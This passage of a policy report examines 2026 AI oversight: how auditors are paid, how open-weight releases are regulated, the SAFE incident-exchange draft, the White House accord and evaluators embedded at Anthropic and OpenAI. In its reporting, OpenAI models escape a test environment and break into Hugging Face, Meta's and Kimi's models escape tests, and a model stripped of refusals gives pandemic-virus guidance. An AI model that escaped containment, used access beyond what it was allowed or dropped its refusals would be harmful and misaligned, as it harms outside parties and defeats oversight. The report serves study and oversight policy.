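Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors who can do the same job. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people test frontier AI for safety at specialised organisations, and many specialise further. Random assignment could send a group that studies deception to assess whether a model can help with viruses. A central body could instead keep a list for each speciality, but some lists would be so short that a developer could guess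 which auditor it would get.

Having few evaluators has one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors, even those paid by their clients, have better incentives to do good work in concentrated markets, where reputation counts for more. A well-known AI evaluator that missed a disaster might never recover. But Duflo and colleagues add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

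### The evaluator's incentives: an illustration

The following example uses invented numbers and considers only money. An evaluator has found signs that a model is dangerous and can either report them bluntly or obscure them with cautious language.

A blunt report raises the evaluator's chance of losing the developer's future contracts by 50 percentage points. Those contracts would bring $1.2 million in profit, so a blunt report costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If the evaluator buries the finding, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the omission, which would cost it $4 million in lost reputation, or $200,000 on average. The evaluator is therefore $400,000 better off burying the finding, and burying it would stay cheaper until the chance of exposure reached 15% ($600,000 divided by $4 million).

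Now suppose a central body assigns evaluators and pays them from a common fund. The developer no longer controls the evaluator's next contract, so the evaluator loses no money by reporting a finding bluntly. Burying it still costs the evaluator $200,000, so reporting it is now the better financial choice, even though the chance of exposure hasn't changed.

The benefit disappears if the evaluator also sells the developer other services and would lose $300,000 of that business on average by writing a blunt report. Back-checks by a second team can restore it. If the team checks 20% of reports and detects a hidden hazard three times out of four, it exposes 15% of hidden hazards. Together with the original 5% chance of exposure, this brings the total to 1 − (0.85 × 0.95), or about 19%, and raises the average cost of hiding a hazard to $770,000.

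| Arrangement | Cost of a blunt report | Cost of burying the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Central assignment and payment | $0 | $200,000 |
| Central assignment, but the evaluator sells the developer other services | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, with back-checks | $300,000 | $770,000 |

Back-checks alone would also make honesty more profitable here, since $770,000 is more than $600,000. But Duflo and colleagues warn that a reputation for leniency can win an auditor other clients. If that reputation were worth another $200,000, hiding the finding would again be more profitable.

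A central fund wouldn't help evaluators such as METR much, because they depend on developers for access but not for fees. For them, the closest equivalent of Gujarat's central fund is Thurnherr and colleagues' suggestion that a public body negotiate access, especially if it also chose which evaluator to send.

### Who answers for what

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant decision. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, and platforms for showing where a model came from and keeping its files intact. Companies that build products with the model would be responsible for what it can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

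Buytaert once wanted a software equivalent of the US drug regulator but now prefers the way governments regulate cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence or, in many states, face liability for serving a visibly drunk customer. Similarly, a company that lets an AI agent edit its website can make deletions reversible and require a person to approve them, which the model's developer can't do for every customer.

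This works well for accidents at honest businesses but much less well against attackers who run the model privately, because they control every decision after the download and won't obey the rules. Someone who strips out a model's refusals and republishes it may also escape a developer's duties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as a significant modification under European guidelines.

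Buytaert accepts that the release of an open model may be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, so a government could block it, but only with clear evidence that two conditions are met. The release would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few developers publish the tests that would provide it.

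### Could restriction make things worse?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further and argues that restricting open models could reduce safety. Most countries can't train advanced models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. For the other countries, a downloadable model is one of the few ways to have AI they control. If governments block such models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to obtain models through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers that Western regulators can't supervise.

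The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the total danger, since many other people may have obeyed them. Blocking weights also differs from blocking chips, because if nobody publishes a model, people have no file to pass around unless somebody steals one. Gomes's argument is much stronger when a developer in another country is about to publish something similar.

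Gomes proposes combining open weights with hardware controls, such as chips that can prove what they are running and limits on large jobs that lack such proof. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee these controls. They might eventually restrain people who need a data centre, but would do little about a small model on an existing laptop. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

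### One imagined release

Suppose a company finishes an open-weight model that is close to the best closed ones. In its tampering evaluation, the company finds that the modified model helps beginners fix failed virus experiments better than any other open model. Some closed models have the same skill, but their filters usually block such requests. Hospitals and universities want the new model, and a foreign rival will probably publish a similar one in six months.

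By the criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues, a government institute would probably write a further test if the test required secret information, and the institute would need enough access to tamper with the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check the company's work and give its board a full report. The company would still make the decision under both approaches.

Özcan and colleagues propose that the company compare the results with a threshold set by a safety institute. If the model exceeded the threshold, only approved researchers could download the weights, and a government would enforce the restriction. In practice, the institute would largely decide whether to restrict the weights when it chose the threshold.

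Buytaert would let the company publish unless the government could show that both conditions held. The first might well hold, because users could remove any filters from the open model. The second would depend on what people could do with six months. A block could be worthwhile if laboratories that make DNA to order used the time to improve their screening, but if nobody prepared, it would mostly delay the same danger. Gomes would ask what the hospitals and foreign universities were supposed to use in the meantime, and would probably prefer cheap, monitored access to a plain refusal.

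The sharpest disagreement is over what to do when tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues want a model opened only when credible evidence shows that its developer can manage the risks, so a model with inconclusive results would stay restricted. Buytaert wants a model blocked only when there is clear evidence of danger, so that model would be released. Better-paid and more independent auditors could make inconclusive results less common, but they couldn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Until a government does, the company decides, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

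## July to August 2026: Nvidia and the Linux Foundation form an industry alliance

In the summer of 2026, companies that build on open models, host them or sell chips to run them began working together on AI security. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, and eight days later the alliance's members proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI accidents. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance in September. Most of the alliance's work helps organisations run AI agents safely, whichever model they use, and little of it limits what someone can do with an open model after tampering with it.

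### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier in July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's production systems. After closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and examined more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

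GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it seldom refuses hacking tasks. CAISI and SaferAI had reported this as a weakness, because the model would help criminals too.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse their requests. It doesn't show that everybody needs the weights, since a closed developer could turn off its filters for security teams it had already vetted. But Hugging Face would then have had to send sensitive logs to an outside company, and one of the obvious candidates was the company whose models had just broken in.

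### A letter to policymakers

On 24 July, 25 organisations signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic didn't sign.

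The signatories asked American policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as an ordinary way to improve a model, and wanted narrow laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique. Distillation was in dispute at the time because of the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

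In the version NVIDIA published, the signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For open models, that standard has a problem that NTIA identified in 2024. The weights are already public by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sceptical of advanced open models because nobody can recall them. He stayed out of the alliance that followed, citing the danger that people would turn open models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety tests of all AI models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

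Axios suggests that a company's business can help predict its position. This works for Nvidia and Anthropic but less well for OpenAI and Google, though both also publish some open models, and signing a letter commits a company to little.

### What the alliance set out to do

Nvidia launched the alliance on the Monday after the letter, the day by which Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 inaugural partners. Eight days later the alliance had more than 120, including cloud providers, security firms, Visa, Siemens and several developers of open models.

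The alliance's stated mission is to give defenders everywhere advanced open tools they can trust and control. Nvidia said the alliance would build on OpenSSF and Akrites, another Linux Foundation initiative, in its work on fixing and disclosing software flaws. Nvidia accepted that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but said such risks weren't unique to open systems. It also said the world needs both open and closed models.

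Nvidia asked governments for a little more than the letter did. It wanted them to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", avoid blanket restrictions on advanced open systems, and invest with companies in attack simulators and other shared testing tools. The Linux Foundation made similar requests, but added that openness alone doesn't guarantee trust and that AI still needs rigorous testing and human oversight.

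### What the tools protect

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model information and lets it use tools. Most of the contributions described in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* concern the harness and the systems around it. The Linux Foundation argues that safety discussions have focused on the model even though the harness determines how an agent behaves in practice.

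That holds for a bank that runs an agent on its own network. If an email tricks the agent into trying to send customer records out, a harness that forbids outside transfers can block it. But an attacker who downloads the same model can write a harness without that rule. The table applies this distinction to some of the contributed tools.

| Tool and contributor | What it does for an honest user | What it does about an attacker's private copy of a model |
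|---|---|---|
| OpenShell (Nvidia) | limits what an agent can see and do | nothing, because the attacker can leave it out |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | detects unsafe text and images | nothing on the attacker's machine |
| Safetensors (Hugging Face) | stores weights in a file that can't run hidden code | nothing about the model's abilities |
| Cedar (Amazon) | enforces rules about who may do what in a company's systems | can block forbidden requests to systems that use it |
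| VulnHunter (Capital One) | looks for security flaws in code | leaves fewer flaws to exploit, if somebody fixes them |

The last two rows show how the alliance could reduce the harm from a tampered model without changing the model. If defenders repair flaws before attackers find them, attackers using a model with its refusals removed have fewer flaws to exploit. This helps in cybersecurity but has no equivalent for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the target.

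A few contributions deal more directly with models. Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT let testers look for jailbreaks and similar weaknesses. The software company Cognition published an evaluation of models derived from open ones and found that further training could reduce their alignment and security risks. This helps a business that wants a well-behaved model, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can undo the improvement with more training.

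Nvidia's August list contains no tampering evaluation and no method for making weights resist tampering. One alliance partner, EleutherAI, has relevant experience, having trained the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation also formed the Appia Foundation, which develops testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for verifying and auditing AI models (Linux Foundation, 2026). A shared standard for tampering evaluations would probably fit better there than among tools for securing agents.

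### How SAFE would work

On 4 August the Linux Foundation published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and asked for comments. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate AI security failures privately, so others don't learn from them.

Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud and evaluation providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. After an incident, a member would do the following:

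1. Decide whether the event is reportable. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three main triggers: an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without permission, it breaches confidential information, or it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses.
2. Preserve the evidence. This includes prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and credentials, the versions of the model and safeguards, and any human approvals.
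3. Tell the affected organisation as soon as possible. Customers whose data may be exposed would hear within 72 hours.
4. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
5. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft.
6. Report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them. For example, after an agent accidentally reached a real system, SAFE might recommend blocking all network connections by default, having an independent party check the isolation, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that reviewers would also ask whether a cloud, data or evaluation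 partner had broken an assumed protection.

That question fits the case in which Irregular mistakenly gave Meta's model internet access. The drafters wrote that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so under SAFE, Meta couldn't have avoided a report by explaining that the model was supposed to be in a simulation.

SAFE could also publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and advice on responding to them, but the original reports would stay confidential. The 30-day public report is the least settled part, because a company could cite legal constraints to withhold the details that outsiders most need.

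A member that missed a deadline would apparently face no fine. The Linux Foundation says SAFE is for learning rather than blame or enforcement, and joining is voluntary. Regulators and injured parties would keep any legal rights they already have.

The draft's scope is narrower than some researchers would want. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. A tampered model helping somebody plan a biological attack would clearly qualify. But SAFE's main triggers concern intrusions and leaked information, and the person running the tampered model would be unlikely to report it. If that person used the model to hack a company, the victim could still share what it saw, as Hugging Face might have done in July.

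Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga wants SAFE to also cover failures inside a company, since most AI activity takes place there. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, he adds that an incident may be an action the AI failed to take.

SAFE was still a request for comments on 2 September, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the alliance's website, described it as one and gave no final version or start date.

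### The comparison with aviation

The drafters modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received roughly two million reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1970s. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, describes using the system. He had flown into restricted airspace believing he had clearance, after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake could have killed someone on another day.

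Accascina reported his mistake because he could safely send it to NASA, which doesn't regulate or employ pilots. NASA protected his identity, and reporting promptly gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but anyone can read NASA's database and safety bulletins.

SAFE doesn't offer companies the same protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* objects that SAFE has no independent organisation to hold the data and no legal shield. The records a company keeps so that others can learn from them could therefore help someone sue that company. This objection is serious because SAFE asks for prompts, credentials and a complete account of what went wrong.

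Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness to a flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. The comparison mixes two parts of aviation safety. NASA mostly collects people's own accounts of events in which nobody was hurt, while flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain them. SAFE would request data like a flight recorder's without having those powers.

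Supporters think companies will take part anyway. Cybersecurity firms already exchange information about threats, and Julien Soriano, another vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells software for collecting the kind of evidence SAFE needs. He argues that SAFE can work if engineers rather than lawyers run the discussions. He thinks legal disclosure rules, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline, encourage companies to share the minimum. SAFE also has a four-day deadline, but the first report would be confidential.

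The strongest argument for SAFE is that it could cover failures that existing systems for reporting software flaws can't handle. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no flaw to name or patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Other companies could learn from an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, but they normally never hear of it.

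Near misses are also the easiest events to hide. A company whose agent breaks into Hugging Face can expect the news to come out, so it loses little more by reporting it, but it could keep quiet about a near miss with almost no risk. Without immunity, SAFE may therefore receive mostly reports of incidents that were about to become public anyway.

Lawmakers could grant immunity, but Justin Philip Flores, in a comment on Accascina's article, doubts they would after the summer's break-ins. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot files a report, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies disclosed them. A reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has looked for, and according to Flores, Anthropic didn't check its own logs until OpenAI had announced its incident.

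Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. He wants industry to go ahead, keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. He would let the company that failed correct errors and point out dangers, but he doesn't think it should be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

### Neutral between whom?

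The Linux Foundation has a good record of getting rivals to work together. In December 2025 it launched the Agentic AI Foundation as a neutral home for work on AI agents, as PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* reports. That body now has more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to BriefGlance's *Securing the Future*. In March 2026 the same four companies and Amazon's cloud business were among the donors who gave $12.5 million for the Linux Foundation's work on open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026).

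Moving the new alliance to a neutral host doesn't answer Anthropic's specific objection to it. Anthropic evidently doesn't object to the Linux Foundation as a host, and it doesn't avoid industry security groups, since one of its employees co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee. The Linux Foundation can be impartial between Cisco and CrowdStrike and still take a side on how governments should treat open weights. It signed the July letter and asked policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets.

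The two positions may be closer than they look. The alliance opposes blanket restrictions, and Amodei wants mandatory tests, which wouldn't necessarily stop most releases. But the alliance hasn't proposed a test that an open model should have to pass, so the two sides have no text to negotiate over.

As with Google's role in CoSAI, Nvidia's interest in selling chips is more likely to affect which projects the alliance chooses than how good the tools are. Customers who trust AI agents will run more of them, so Nvidia has good reason to want agents to be secure. But treating safety as a property of the whole system conveniently draws attention away from the decision to publish weights. That view of safety is also technically correct for organisations that deploy agents, which is one reason so many of them joined.

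A conflict would arise if SAFE's reports showed that agents built on one popular open model caused an unusually large share of accidents. Customers would want to know, but the finding would weaken the alliance's case to governments. The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings. Whether that would work in practice depends on who appoints SAFE's leaders and who can delay publication.

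Those rules belong in a charter like OpenSSF's, which lets people join technical work whether or not they are members. In early September the alliance's website showed neither a charter nor a board. The move to the Linux Foundation had ended Nvidia's formal responsibility for the alliance, but outsiders couldn't yet tell how much influence Nvidia had kept.

### Who is missing

Nvidia's published list of partners does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although three of the four signed the letter. It also does not include METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI or CAISI. Under the SAFE draft, government bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". That would keep regulators from running a confidential exchange, which may make companies more willing to talk, but it would also leave SAFE without a public body in NASA's role.

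Accascina thinks this will be hard to fix later. He worked on the 1998 American policy paper that led to ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet addresses, and says ICANN's international legitimacy took almost twenty years to catch up with its responsibilities. He suggests giving public institutions a say in how SAFE classifies incidents and distributes lessons, but no veto or access to confidential reports.

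The leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are also missing from the alliance. An American company that deploys Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could report an accident to SAFE, but Z.ai would have to learn of the problem some other way to correct it in the next version.

The leading closed developers have other channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats confidentially. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has procedures for this. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists jailbreaks, poisoned training data and information about chemical and biological risks. This sharing covers more than SAFE does in the area where tampered open models could do the most damage.

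OpenAI proposed a third route in September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It wants the existing network of government AI institutes to develop common measurements and ways to classify, track and report incidents. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend them as a licensing system or a requirement to test models before release. This would give public institutes the role that SAFE's drafters withheld from them. It could also split the evidence about an incident. After another break-in like July's, Hugging Face might report through SAFE what happened to its servers, while OpenAI reported through a government institute what its models did, and someone would have to combine the two accounts.

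## August to December 2026: governments and companies settle who is checked and by whom

In the summer of 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models that left out open-weight ones. In September six American companies promised President Trump they would work with outside auditors, and by November Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. The European Union already had binding rules that cover the largest open models, and members of the US Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block a model's release.

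### A review that leaves out open models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking skill to help decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences or approvals.

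An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the order was meant only for models with a real jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version.

Trump's order doesn't mention open weights, but officials told companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August that the government's tests would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter). The administration didn't plan to publish the finished framework, so outsiders know it mostly from such accounts. Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a covered model must be closed, state of the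 art and a risk to national security, but that officials hadn't clearly defined the last two conditions. 오, in *WSJ "美 개방형 AI모델, 당국의 사전 검증 대상에서 제외*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be expected to submit models, while Meta and SpaceX might not be. Officials also said they might add open models later (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*).

The White House didn't explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which makes a safety review of it fairly ineffective, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's. The second reason fits what officials have said since. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".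 In November a White House official described its policy as "strong support" for open weights. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Trump and Vice-President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models.

The exemption may not help the developers it spares. They face fewer obstacles than OpenAI or Google, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others didn't know whether they could volunteer a model.

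The order also separates the review from much of the government's experience with open models. CAISI had tested DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, but the officials designing the review only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The NSA decides which models qualify for it.

### Is there any point in testing an open model?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. Meta is the main example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during Irregular's misconfigured test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd for the government to examine 1.1 but not 1.2,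 which Meta couldn't switch off once the weights were public. The Journal's sources thought Meta's models might fall outside the review anyway, in which case the government would examine neither. MacCarthy also cites researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

The usual reply is that attackers will use a copy of the model with its refusals removed, not the version the government tested. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked such a copy of a Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy responds that fine-tuning or distillation can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this risk is no reason to leave safeguards out.

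That response could be stronger. Distillation trains a second model without removing the first one's filters, and a closed developer can cut off a customer who abuses its fine-tuning service. A better response would cite the design of the review. The classified test measures how well a model can hack, and removing refusals leaves that skill mostly intact. So a test of an open model before release would be a reasonable guide to the hacking ability attackers will soon have, although further training might increase it. The review also gives trusted partners time to repair their systems, which matters more for an open model because its developer can't tighten any filters after release. Z.ai did something similar when it gave vetted security partners GLM-5.3 first.

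The objection is valid against a review that only checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. It also leaves open what happens when a model does badly. MacCarthy accepts that reviews need to be backed by a ban. The reporter Tony Peng says that published weights spread worldwide in minutes and that a ban would only stop law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which American law can reach. That is plausible for a model as large as Kimi K3, but much less so for one that fits on a laptop.

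### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

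1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
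4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the job as done, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start".

The dates came later, on 3 December, when the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

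Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false pollution reports in Gujarat. Some states are going further. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits.

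The accord seems to cover open models. The signatories addressed it to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, with no exception for open weights. Nvidia's signature also suggests a broad reading, because the language models it is known for, the Nemotron series, are open, and it would have promised very little if the accord covered only closed models. The question also matters for Meta, because of Muse Spark 1.2, and for xAI, which has published the weights of older Grok models.

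Much then depends on how "frontier" is defined. The strongest open models count under Brundage and colleagues' definition, but a company could plausibly say that its open model doesn't meet the "state-of-the-art" condition reported in August.

For an open model that does qualify, the first layer works normally during training, but after release it covers only the copies the company hosts. The outside auditor would have to finish before the company releases the weights to make much difference, and none of the four commitments ties the audit to a release date.

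Crowell & Moring observe that far more companies deploy models than train them, and that it's unclear whether deployers will follow the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both rent out open models through their clouds, so they can see some of the use that the original developers can't.

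### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams. Anthropic compared the six to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator of advanced models needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

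NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

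OpenAI followed on 16 November with a safety agreement involving four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will do two assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

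Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. It will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it when used internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

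| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | internal systems roughly equal to those of the risk teams | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records for the agreed claims |
| Talking to staff | much as a colleague would | approved employees, though Apollo can propose others |
| Off limits | customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
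| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | two reports, but claims learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can publicly dispute | confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The rule on conversations could keep Apollo from publishing important information. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had cut an important test short, Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

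In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the company hasn't delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff message one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen and their work is valuable, but he also thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's pledge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot a first step toward broader rights.

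The arrangements help with open models only indirectly, because OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, and Anthropic's leading models are closed. But an evaluator already working inside OpenAI before its next open release could answer questions that METR couldn't answer about gpt-oss, such as what the company's internal thresholds were. The evaluator's scope would first have to include those questions.

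Embedded evaluators could also supply the early warning that NTIA wanted in 2024. If METR finds a dangerous new skill in an unreleased Claude model, open models may well have it within a year. A published finding would give banks and hospitals longer to prepare than a test of the open model would, provided the redactions don't remove the details they need.

Neither company's programme covers Nvidia, Meta or the Chinese developers. The two companies also choose their own evaluators, though Anthropic has had early talks with an unusual candidate, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it was the victim of a closed developer's agents, so it would have little reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

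### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers that publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

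The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

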